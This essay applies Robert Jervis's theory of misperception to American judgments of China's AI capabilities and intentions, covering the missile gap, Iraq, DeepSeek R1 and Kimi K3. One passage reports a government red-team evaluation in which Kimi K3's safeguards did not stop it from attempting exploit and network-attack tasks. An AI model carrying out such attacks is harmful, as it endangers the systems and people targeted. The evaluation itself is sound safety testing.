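# Jervis's theory of misperception and the assessment of rivals' AI capabilities

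## What Jervis said about how states misjudge each other

In the study of international politics, a misperception is a mistaken belief about another actor's intentions, capabilities or likely reactions. A government acting on such a belief may arm against a neighbour that meant no harm, or make concessions to one that responds by demanding more.

Robert Jervis (1940–2021), a political scientist at Columbia University, drew on psychology and diplomatic history to explain how states come to misjudge each other, most fully in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In 2006 he received a National Academy of Sciences award for behavioural research that helps prevent nuclear war, according to the curriculum vitae published by Columbia's school of international affairs.

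Jervis drew his cases mostly from the two world wars and the Cold War. American officials judging Chinese AI face two questions that the leaders he studied also faced. One is about a rival's capabilities, such as how well its models perform or how much computing power it has. The other is about its intentions, meaning what it would choose to do across a range of future circumstances. Jervis wrote far more about intentions, which limits how directly his work applies to AI.

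### How beliefs shape evidence

Jervis's research note *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) already contains much of the theory, set out in fourteen numbered hypotheses. Hypothesis 1, the foundation for the rest, is that decision-makers fit new information into the theories and images they already hold, and that those theories partly determine what they notice. This tendency is stronger when the evidence is ambiguous and when the person is confident in the theory.

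Jervis took his main illustration from an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman. They showed playing cards to people, including some with mismatched suit and colour, such as a red spade or a black diamond. People needed a longer look to recognise the mismatched cards than the normal ones, and at first some mistook a mismatched card for a normal one. Once a person had correctly identified one mismatched card, they recognised the others much more quickly. But a person whose wrong guess had been partly confirmed tended to stick to it, whatever appeared next.

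Hypothesis 2 is that scholars and decision-makers err more often by being too closed to new information than by being too ready to change their minds. Bismarck's reputation is a good example, though Jervis used it to make a point about the influence of past events. For at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, most European statesmen thought that the German chancellor had aggressive plans, when his main aim was to protect the status quo. His manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like his earlier manoeuvres to prepare for war.

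Jervis's Hypothesis 3 is that people fit contradictory information into their existing views more easily when it comes bit by bit, because they can dismiss each piece or add a small exception to the rule. The same information arriving all at once is more likely to change their minds. Jervis gave no historical example of this, but his account of Hitler comes close. As long as Hitler demanded only areas where ethnic Germans lived, each demand was compatible with the limited aim of uniting the Germans. The takeover of Czechoslovakia in March 1939 (the paper misdates it to 1938) did not fit that aim, and it convinced the appeasers that they had to stop him.

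Jervis used that episode to illustrate Hypothesis 14, which is that people overlook how evidence consistent with their own theory may be just as consistent with another. In 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships heading towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and the ships' course seemed to confirm this. But the course was equally consistent with an invasion of Norway, which is what the Germans were carrying out.

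Jervis's Hypothesis 4 is that misperception is hardest to correct when the observer has no concept for what is happening, as with China's picture of the Western world in the mid-nineteenth century. It is easier to correct when the observer knows the concept but thinks nothing real corresponds to it, and easiest when the observer accepts the concept but has not applied it to the case at hand. British and French leaders in the 1930s, for example, knew that a Napoleon was possible but did not think Hitler was one. Jervis added that a government without the concept is not always the slowest to learn, because it may blunder so badly that it soon realises something is wrong.

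### Why Jervis did not call this irrational

Jervis disagreed with some of the psychologists he drew on, who read the evidence behind these hypotheses as a list of mental failings. Charles Osgood, for instance, saw an illogical craving for consistency in Westerners who distrusted any proposal that the Soviets praised. Jervis argued that someone who believes the Soviet Union is aggressive has good reason to be suspicious of what it praises. He reserved "irrational" for people acting under pressures they would not accept as legitimate if they were aware of them.

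More fundamentally, Jervis argued that nobody can reason without prior beliefs. Facts mean nothing without hypotheses to interpret them, and a scientist who abandoned a well-supported theory at every odd reading would get nowhere. But prior beliefs can also make people miss discoveries. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, dismissed this as unreasonable, and so missed the chance to discover Neptune. Jervis thought we should be slow to condemn him, because explaining away deviations is part of ordinary research and usually turns out to be correct.

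The evidence in foreign policy is also worse. Jervis compared interpreting it to looking with one eye at a sphere of unknown size. A golf ball close by and a basketball further off can make the same image on the retina, so an observer can choose the wrong ball without really distorting the evidence.

Jervis argued that Winston Churchill, like Neville Chamberlain, fitted each ambiguous piece of evidence into a view he already held. Churchill's view happened to be correct, but he did not examine each Nazi action with an open mind to see whether the appeasers could explain it better. Jervis allowed one difference in a footnote. To the extent that fear of war influenced the appeasers' reading of Hitler, their reasoning had an illogical element that their opponents' lacked. Jervis returned to the problem twenty years later in *War and Misperception* (1988), which discusses Robert Vansittart, the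 British Foreign Office official who saw early on that Hitler meant to overturn the status quo. Vansittart attributed his insight to knowing the Germans better than the military men who disagreed with him, but it is not clear that he had more evidence or reasoned better than they did.

Showing that analysts have bent evidence to fit their beliefs does not show that the beliefs are false, because hawks and doves both do this, including those who turn out to be right. This makes Jervis's theory fairer to the people it describes but less useful against an opponent in a current dispute, since it explains how an error persists without identifying who has made it.

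Jervis was sceptical of wishful thinking as an explanation too. He thought that when people's hopes and expectations conflict, their expectations usually have more influence on what they perceive. The United States badly misjudged the political climate in Cuba at the time of the Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961. A general belief that communist governments are unpopular would have led to the same mistake even without wishful thinking.

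### Hostility, coordination and one's own innocence

Several of the hypotheses concern how people misjudge an opponent. Hypothesis 8 holds that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. Some officials think it is their job to be suspicious, and many leaders think it is safer to assume the worst. People who don't see themselves as a threat also find it hard to believe that others might. Jervis based the hypothesis on an impression that history contains more false alarms than missed threats, and he cited no particular case for it. Elsewhere in the note he wrote that permanent officials in the British Foreign Office overestimated German aggressiveness before 1914. By 1988 he was less sure, and wrote that nobody could yet say whether the British had judged Germany correctly. He still thought that exaggerating hostility was the more common error, partly because threatening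 acts are dramatic and cooperative ones attract little notice. The Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War, for example, made little impression.

Even if Hypothesis 8 is true, a government might sensibly leave the bias alone. Misplaced suspicion can set off a needless arms race, and misplaced trust can leave a state exposed to a hostile rival. Jervis conceded that suspicion is the better bet if the arms race seems the smaller danger, given the likelihood and harm of each mistake. Much then depends on an honest estimate of the harm an arms race would do. Jervis quoted Richard Perle, later a senior Pentagon official, as arguing that when in doubt about Soviet intentions the United States should build up its arms, since the worst outcome would be wasted money. That argument leaves out how a frightened rival would respond to the buildup.

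Hypothesis 9 is that actors see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. They know about the bargaining and muddle inside their own government but see only the other side's finished policy. Jervis again gave no example for this hypothesis, but one he used for a neighbouring hypothesis fits well. In the late 1880s the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's conduct was official policy.

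Under Jervis's Hypothesis 11, we overestimate our influence on others when they do what we want. American representatives who protested to the new Bolshevik government thought they had largely caused its later change of position. When others do something unwelcome, we attribute it to their motives and overlook our own part. Chamberlain did not see that Hitler was acting partly on a belief that the British were weak. Jervis thought leaders more often fail to see that the other side is acting out of fear of them.

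Actors who do not hide their intentions also assume that others understand them (Hypothesis 12), which makes that failure worse. Before 1914 the British did not think of themselves as selfish, and few could imagine how they looked from Berlin. Thomas Sanderson, a retired official, wrote that to a foreigner reading the British press the Empire must look like "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe", but he persuaded hardly anyone. Jervis later gave an example from the Korean War. As American troops advanced towards the Chinese border in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene, because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders concluded that only unremitting hostility could explain it.

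Jervis's Hypothesis 13 holds that states find it hard to see that an opponent fears them, and often harder to see that it does not care about the issue they care about most. The opponent may be "playing an entirely different game". In 1918, for example, the Allies were absorbed in the war against Germany and could not understand why the Bolsheviks were occupied with something else.

The remaining hypotheses deal with communication. Messages are misunderstood when sender and receiver have different concerns in mind (Hypothesis 5), when people have worked on a plan for so long that its meaning seems obvious to them (6), and when an action does not turn out as planned (7). Observers also tend to mistake a foreign ministry's position for that of the whole government (10).

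### The five safeguards

Jervis did not think that governments could escape these problems, but he did think they could reduce them. He proposed five safeguards:

1. Decision-makers should know that they read evidence through the theories they expect it to confirm, and should look harder at evidence that others think contradicts them.
2. They should be suspicious when several of their beliefs support the same conclusion without any logical link between them. In the winter of 1939, Finns who thought that granting the Soviet Union a military base would be disastrous also thought that the Soviets would back down if refused. How much a concession would hurt has little to do with whether a refusal would work.
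3. They should state their assumptions and predictions explicitly, and decide before events occur what would count against their theory.
4. They should keep people and organisations from staking their main task, careers or identity on one image of an opponent. Jervis's example was the CIA, which would have lost its special place in government if espionage and subversion had stopped mattering, and which read the world accordingly.
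5. They should build conflicting biases into the process by appointing devil's advocates, preferably people who believe the unpopular view and have a stake in it. In 1962 ships with unusually large hatches were sailing to Cuba high in the water, which meant a bulky but light cargo. Jervis thought that only someone out to prove that Moscow would take great risks was likely to notice, and to conclude that the cargo was missiles.

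Jervis admitted that these safeguards cost money and cause internal quarrels, and he offered no evidence that governments that use them make fewer mistakes. The third is probably the easiest for an outsider to check, who only has to see whether a prediction was written down in advance.

### The security dilemma and two models of conflict

States can end up in conflict without misreading each other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) describes how steps one state takes for its own safety can make another state less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also raid German trade and cut off German colonies, whatever the British intended.

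Jervis explained the logic with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters cooperate they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter ranks the outcomes in the same order:

1. everyone hunts the stag (mutual disarmament);
2. I chase a rabbit while the others wait (I am armed and they are not);
3. everyone chases rabbits (an arms race);
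4. I wait while someone else chases a rabbit (they are armed and I am not).

In a stag hunt, all the hunters would prefer to catch the stag together, but they may still chase rabbits because each doubts that the others will cooperate. The severity of the problem depends largely on how much a hunter, or a state, would lose by cooperating when others don't. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show itself because it was an island, but Austria couldn't because it had strong neighbours on all sides.

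People also make the dilemma worse by the way they frame it. A British army memorandum of 1903 compared three possible outcomes for a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. It recommended building. Jervis noted that the memorandum left out the option of neither side building, and that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

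Chapter 3 of the 1976 book adds misperception to this picture and sets out two rival accounts of how conflict starts. In the spiral model, states that mainly want safety arm against each other out of mutual fear. In the deterrence model, conflict starts because an aggressor thinks its opponents are weak or irresolute. Jervis wrote only of "deterrence"; the name "deterrence model" comes from an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, which lays out the steps of each model.

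In the spiral model, trouble begins when one state punishes or threatens another, expecting better behaviour. The other is frightened or angry and becomes more belligerent. The first decides that its punishment was too mild and adds more, until two states with minor differences are close to war. In the deterrence model, trouble begins with a concession. The state that receives it concludes that threats work, makes further demands, and ignores warnings when the other state finally decides to resist. Conciliation is therefore safer than threats if the spiral model fits, but riskier than firmness if the deterrence model fits.

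Whether the spiral model or the deterrence model applies depends mostly on what the rival wants. An offer that calms a frightened state may embolden an aggressive one. In the 1968 note, Jervis had already argued that spiral theorists and supporters of deterrence really disagreed about Soviet intentions, not about how international politics works. He sharply criticized the spiral theorists for assuming, with little or no evidence, that the Soviet Union was acting out of fear. MIT OpenCourseWare lists further conditions, including whether the rival sees itself as an aggressor and whether the concession would strengthen it in the next dispute.

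Rising tension between two states does not show whether misperception caused their conflict. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s, and they often misread each other. But Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than allow it. Jervis pointed out in 1988 that the escalation revealed a conflict that already existed. He later took a similar view of the Cold War. In *Introduction*, an essay on Jervis's influence, Gavin recalls being stunned that Jervis, of all people, was arguing that the security dilemma had not caused it.

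Since intentions are so hard to establish, Jervis wanted policies that would not fail disastrously if the assumption behind them proved wrong. A state following such a policy would make threats and show that it was willing to fight, while also reassuring the other side and taking its interests seriously. He thought neither governments nor academics had worked out how to do this.

### From intentions to capabilities

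The 1968 note is explicitly about misperceived intentions. Jervis took up capabilities more fully in 1988, when he listed errors made before both world wars. Before the First World War, all the participants expected a short war. Before the Second World War, few people foresaw that a rapid German armoured offensive would bring down France, many greatly overestimated the power of strategic bombing, and the British thought the German economy was more fragile than it was. Jervis thought the leaders of 1914 might well have held back if they had known that the fighting would last four years.

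Jervis also suggested that estimates of strength go wrong because leaders often choose a policy first and then conclude that the balance of forces permits it. A government that expects diplomacy to fail and its military position to worsen may persuade itself that it can win now, because the alternative is too grim. This explanation gives more weight to the wish to avoid a painful choice than the 1968 note gave to desires of any kind.

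States can also misjudge how a rival views the balance of power. In the 1930s, British leaders debated whether a sound economy or a large army would do more to deter Hitler. Jervis complained in *Deterrence and Perception* that neither side tried as hard as it might have to find out how Hitler judged such things. Other scholars were widening the subject at about the same time. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) examines together how states misjudge the capabilities and intentions of both adversaries and third states.

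None of these works discusses AI, and some of the hypotheses apply to it better than others. Hypotheses 1 to 4 and 14 describe how people handle evidence, so they should apply to a test score or an estimate of computing power much as they do to a diplomatic note. Hypotheses 8, 11 and 12 are about motives, so they help in judging what China wants from AI but not much in judging how good its models are. Hypothesis 9 is relevant to both judgments, since a belief that Chinese companies and ministries follow a single plan affects each of them.

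Jervis expected governments to err towards seeing too much hostility in a rival's intentions. He expected no similar bias in how they judge its capabilities, which they can overestimate or underestimate. He thought war was especially likely when leaders underestimate an adversary's strength while exaggerating its hostility.

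## Judging China's AI capabilities: the missile gap, Iraq, DeepSeek and Kimi K3

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used a rocket of the same type to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets were pulling ahead in long-range missiles. In August 1958 the US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest.

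Those figures described what Soviet industry could build in an all-out programme, and nobody had seen the missiles. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so their failure to find missile bases proved little. Satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even that was probably too high. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a former presidential adviser on nuclear weapons, which puts the count at four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site, against about forty American ones.

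A forecast of a rival's capabilities nearly always includes a guess about its intentions, and the agencies' main mistake was to guess that the Soviets would build as many missiles as they could. Khrushchev instead built very few of the clumsy first-generation missiles and waited for better ones.

Several parties gained from the higher figures. The US Air Force, which stood to receive much of the money for closing the gap, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, its rivals for funds, gave lower ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Khrushchev also gained, and boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. This was threat inflation, meaning that people presented a danger as greater than the evidence supported. Threat inflation can come from honest error as well as self-interest, so having a stake in the higher figures does not show that anyone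 disbelieved them.

Writers on AI have used the episode as a warning. RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023), by the engineer Christopher Mouton, lists an "artificial intelligence gap" among American anxieties about China that recall the missile gap. The 2022 Bulletin article criticized "frothier warnings" about such a gap in Washington when the United States and its allies dominated chips, research and talent. Neither piece mentions Jervis.

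### What went wrong over Iraq

Jervis's most detailed study of a mistaken estimate of capabilities concerns Iraq. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Jervis reviewed the official inquiries in a 2006 article, *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures*, and studied the case again in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), which also examines the CIA's failure to foresee the Iranian revolution.

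Jervis's main explanation was that analysts found the conclusion plausible before they looked at the new evidence. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors in the 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors had discovered that his nuclear programme was much further along than Western agencies had thought, so analysts had good reason to fear a second underestimate. They then read one ambiguous item after another as support for that conclusion. When Iraq bought high-strength aluminium tubes, for example, most agencies took them for centrifuge parts, while specialists at the Energy Department correctly thought they were for artillery rockets.

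Analysts found little direct sign of weapons, and they put this down to Iraq's skill at hiding them. This was plausible, since Iraq had hidden weapons programmes in the early 1990s. But it meant that finding evidence and failing to find it both supported the belief that Iraq had weapons. Jervis thought analysts should have asked what they would expect to see if the programmes existed, and counted the absence of those signs as evidence against them.

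More frequent observation can make a rival seem more active. Analysts saw more activity at suspected Iraqi chemical weapons sites and inferred that production had resumed. The presidential commission on the intelligence failure found that part of the apparent increase came from satellites photographing the sites more often.

Jervis did not think that political pressure was the main cause. Foreign intelligence services, including those of countries that opposed the war, held much the same belief. The CIA also largely resisted White House pressure over the supposed link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, where that pressure was strongest. Jervis accepted that the political climate discouraged the agencies from reconsidering and probably made them sound surer than they should have. Paul Pillar, formerly the senior US intelligence analyst for the Middle East, gave politics a larger role. He wrote in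 2006 that the administration had already decided on war and that analysts felt drawn towards what it wanted to hear.

Jervis thought better analysis probably would not have produced the right answer. Saddam had got rid of his weapons but went on behaving as if he had something to hide, and given what was known in 2002, this seemed much less likely than that he still had them. Careful analysts would still have concluded, wrongly, that Iraq probably had the weapons, but with much less confidence, and they would have admitted how far they were relying on Saddam's record.

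### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, publishing its trained parameters so that anyone could run and test it. R1 performed about as well on mathematics and coding tests as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in American stock market history at the time.

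Some earlier estimates of China's AI capabilities had been too low. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, put the American lead at two or three years, but DeepSeek's R1 showed that in some skills the lead was only months.

Many people then overestimated DeepSeek, which the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, attributed to several coincidences. People compared the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek had spent on computing for an earlier model with the entire budgets of American companies. DeepSeek's app was free and let users watch the model reason, which most of them had not seen before. The release also came just before several American ones, and within two weeks it was clear that the American companies were still ahead, by about eight months on thezvi's estimate. Investors sold Nvidia shares partly because they expected cheaper AI to need fewer chips, though running R1 also required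 chips.

The episode fits well with Jervis's Hypothesis 3, that information changes more minds when it arrives all at once. DeepSeek had published the cost figure in December 2024, but few people outside the field noticed. Markets reacted a month later, when the same figure reached the public together with a strong model and a popular app.

Hypothesis 1 fits the reaction to R1 less well. If people fit new information into their existing beliefs, those who believed in a long American lead should have explained R1 away, but many of them gave up the belief within a week. The effect may be strongest in people who are confident of their theory, and most investors may never have thought hard about Chinese AI. That would explain their reaction, but it would also make the hypothesis difficult to test on a stock market.

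### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that it went straight to first place for front-end coding, the building of the parts of a website that users see, in a ranking by the AI evaluation platform Arena. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) described America's commanding lead as "gone". *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought that a gap of six to eight months had shrunk to "a matter of weeks". But Moonshot itself said that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

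A week later two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of K3's hacking ability. One part used ExploitBench, 41 tasks that require a model to exploit known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, while leading US models averaged 76.2%. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the best US models completed 28.5.

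Neither the coding ranking nor the hacking test measures K3's overall ability, because the ranking covers one skill and hacking may be a particular weakness. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. One hypothesis, which thezvi passed on from another commentator, is that K3 learned partly from Claude models that refuse hacking requests, and so learned less about hacking than about ordinary programming.

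The hacking test was also only partly reassuring. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that K3 beat the previous best open-weight model and completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, but someone who remembered only the scores of 32 and 76 would underestimate a model that anyone could soon download.

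How far K3 corrected an underestimate depends on whose estimate it was. Axios reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in a Chinese lag of six to twelve months, and in April CAISI had put DeepSeek's newest model eight months behind. But on 8 July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated another Chinese model, released in June, level with an American one from December. Anyone following these tests had little to correct. thezvi pointed out that a preliminary score on an index combining many benchmarks put K3 exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The claim that the American lead had vanished overestimated Chinese models, at least in general ability.

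K3 supports Hypothesis 3 better than R1 does. By thezvi's count, there were ten likely occasions for another such scare between R1 and K3, and most passed without changing the general picture, while the gap narrowed step by step. Then one large release persuaded people whom the smaller ones had not. The timing of releases also distorts the picture, because China appears to fall further behind every day until its next model comes out, and then to catch up overnight. Part of the apparent change comes from when people look, as it did with the satellite photographs of Iraq.

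Hypothesis 1 applies to both camps. People who already thought that China was catching up treated first place in one ranking as proof. People who thought that America was well ahead pointed to distillation and to models tuned for benchmarks. Neither camp cited Jervis, and his hypothesis cannot show which was right. His advice to write predictions down in advance is more useful. The blogger scaling01 (2026) did this in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The post predicted that a Chinese model would equal Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, in about March 2027, with a 90% range of 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027.

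### How large the gap is

Most estimates of the lag measure how long ago the best American models performed as well as the best Chinese ones do now. The answer depends heavily on the test. The two indexes that scaling01 compared give very different results for K3, though they draw on some of the same benchmarks.

The index from the testing company Artificial Analysis gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which scaling01 considered a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the scores of many models. A model of capability C is expected to score σ(a(C − D)) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose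 capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Success on a hard benchmark therefore counts for more than another point on an easy one.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models released before K3 and tests only hacking. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* records an interview, held shortly after K3 came out, with the two companies' heads of national security policy.

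| What is compared | Estimated Chinese lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| K3 on the Epoch index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Chinese models on the Epoch index since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 | UK AISI |
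| Anthropic's view after K3 | 6 to 9 months | Freeman Spogli Institute |
| OpenAI's view after K3 | about 6 months | Freeman Spogli Institute |

Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks" thus fairly describes the first row, but most of the other estimates fall between four and nine months. Anthropic's representative added that the lead would be about 18 months without distillation. Outsiders have no good way to check that figure, and it suits a company campaigning against distillation.

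Other reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart, according to Stanford University's AI Index. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. These percentages can't be converted into time, because when most leading models score close to the maximum on a test, several months of progress may add only a point or two.

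Unreleased models make the American lead larger than the backward-looking figures indicate. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 2026, and the company announced it in April without releasing it to the general public. K3 scored far below Mythos Preview on the Epoch index. The March 2027 prediction implies that China would match Mythos Preview 11 months after the announcement, about twice K3's lag behind released models.

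The gap in computing power is larger still. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (November 2026) compared Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia with the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They measured the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They put Horinger at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of Colossus 2, with a wide uncertainty range of 36,000 to 141,000. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

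This comparison covers two sites rather than two countries, so it leaves out the smuggled Nvidia chips and rented foreign data centres that Chinese companies reportedly use. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, found a similar imbalance in chip production, with Huawei set to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. China has evidently built models that are only months behind with much less computing power. Computing power still limits how many people those models can serve, and Anthropic's representative said that Chinese companies were already struggling to meet demand.

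Moonshot has not said what hardware it used to build K3. Some think China can manage without American chips, and Moonshot's partnership with Huawei fits that view. Others suspect chip smuggling and want tighter export controls. Moonshot's silence is consistent with both views, and treating it as proof of smuggling would mean reading missing evidence as concealment, as analysts did with Iraq.

China looks strongest on adoption. O'Brien reported that software developers around the world were using GLM-5.2, and that the American company behind the coding tool Cursor had built one of its main products on an earlier Kimi model. K3 cost about half as much to use as GPT-5.6 Sol. At that price, many customers will accept a model six months behind, so China can gain influence through AI without catching up.

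### Whether the missile gap is a good analogy

In his 1976 book, Jervis argued that people learn from history by noticing what happened more than why it happened, and then apply the lesson to new cases without first checking that the cases are alike in the ways that matter. The Quincy Institute's *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military*, which covers China's armed forces rather than AI, likewise lists faulty historical analogies among the causes of distorted threat estimates.

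The two most popular analogies for Chinese AI both date from the late 1950s but imply opposite conclusions. People who call a release a Sputnik moment mean that America has been complacent and must hurry, while those who talk of a missile gap mean that the alarm is false. Both views were partly right at the time, because the Soviets had launched the first satellite but did not have hundreds of missiles. People who apply either analogy to K3 have usually already decided how important the release is.

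The missile gap also differs from the AI case because Americans then thought they were behind when they were about ten to one ahead. Few people claim that China leads in AI overall, and they disagree about whether the American lead is several months or a few weeks. The American lead in computing power is closer to the old missile ratio, and computing power is also the part of the rivalry that analysts can still estimate from satellite photographs.

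Nobody can count AI capability the way they can count missiles. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, observed that earlier arms races had simple measures, such as the number of battleships or missiles. AI has so many statistics, and so little agreement about which ones matter, that someone can support almost any story by choosing among them carefully. Better photographs settled the missile gap question within about a year, but no single observation could settle the question of AI capability, because people would still disagree about what to measure.

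AI is easier to judge in another way. The Bulletin article cites the engineer Missy Cummings's warning that a country could fake advances in AI and lead its rivals to chase them. That is much harder to do with an open-weight model. American analysts in 1958 could not test a Soviet missile themselves, but anyone with enough hardware can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it for weeks. Such tests can still miss abilities that a better setup would bring out, and UK AISI thought its own tests slightly underestimated the open models. Outsiders also can't test models that Chinese companies have kept to themselves. Chinese officials have a harder time judging American AI, because the strongest American models are closed and their makers hold some of them back.

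## Judging China's intentions: the claim that it is racing to superintelligence

### The commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published an annual report whose top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as AI that at least equals people in every area of thought and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second half of that definition describes superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks.

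The commission set out its evidence in the report's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy. By one estimate, Chinese state bodies had put more than $150 billion into the chip industry since 2014. The government also aimed to raise national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. The commission conceded that the United States led in most of what AI depends on.

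The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the same day in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all in the passages recommending that America race to build it. The 2017 plan's target for the size of China's AI industry in 2030 was only a little above ordinary market forecasts, whereas a government expecting AGI would presumably expect explosive growth. Lovely also listed technical mistakes in the report, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These mistakes cast doubt on the commission's grasp of AI but are not evidence about China.

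Lovely claimed only that the commission had not shown that China was racing, not that he knew it wasn't. Outsiders can't easily check whether the commission's evidence has improved since then. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported that the commission put its 2025 recommendation on the technology race in a classified annex.

### The case for assuming a race

Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the United States had to get to AGI first, that China's progress could surprise it at any time, and that it should not wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than they had thought. This argument does not depend on proof that China is racing. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, most feared being "complacent and asleep at the switch". DeepSeek's release of R1, two months after the report, seemed to support their concerns.

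In May 2025 Kuiken went further, saying he assumed that China's best work was "behind the curtain" and that Americans should assume so "at all times" (The Washington Times, 2025). That may be a sensible rule for planning, but as a belief about China it has the same flaw as the Iraq estimate, because finding no hidden work can never count against it.

The hawks have a better argument about what China might do later. A government that shows little interest in superintelligence today might pursue it hard once it looked achievable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would come to take AGI seriously. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles since 2017, depending on how China rated its technology and economy against those of other countries. If so, China's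 present aims may be a poor guide to what it would want after catching up or falling behind.

Some people who take the rivalry seriously do not want to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this "global Russian roulette". Wang, who then ran Scale AI, had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

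### What China has said and done

Rendall and his co-authors concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public statements or conduct to suggest that it was trying to reach superintelligence first.

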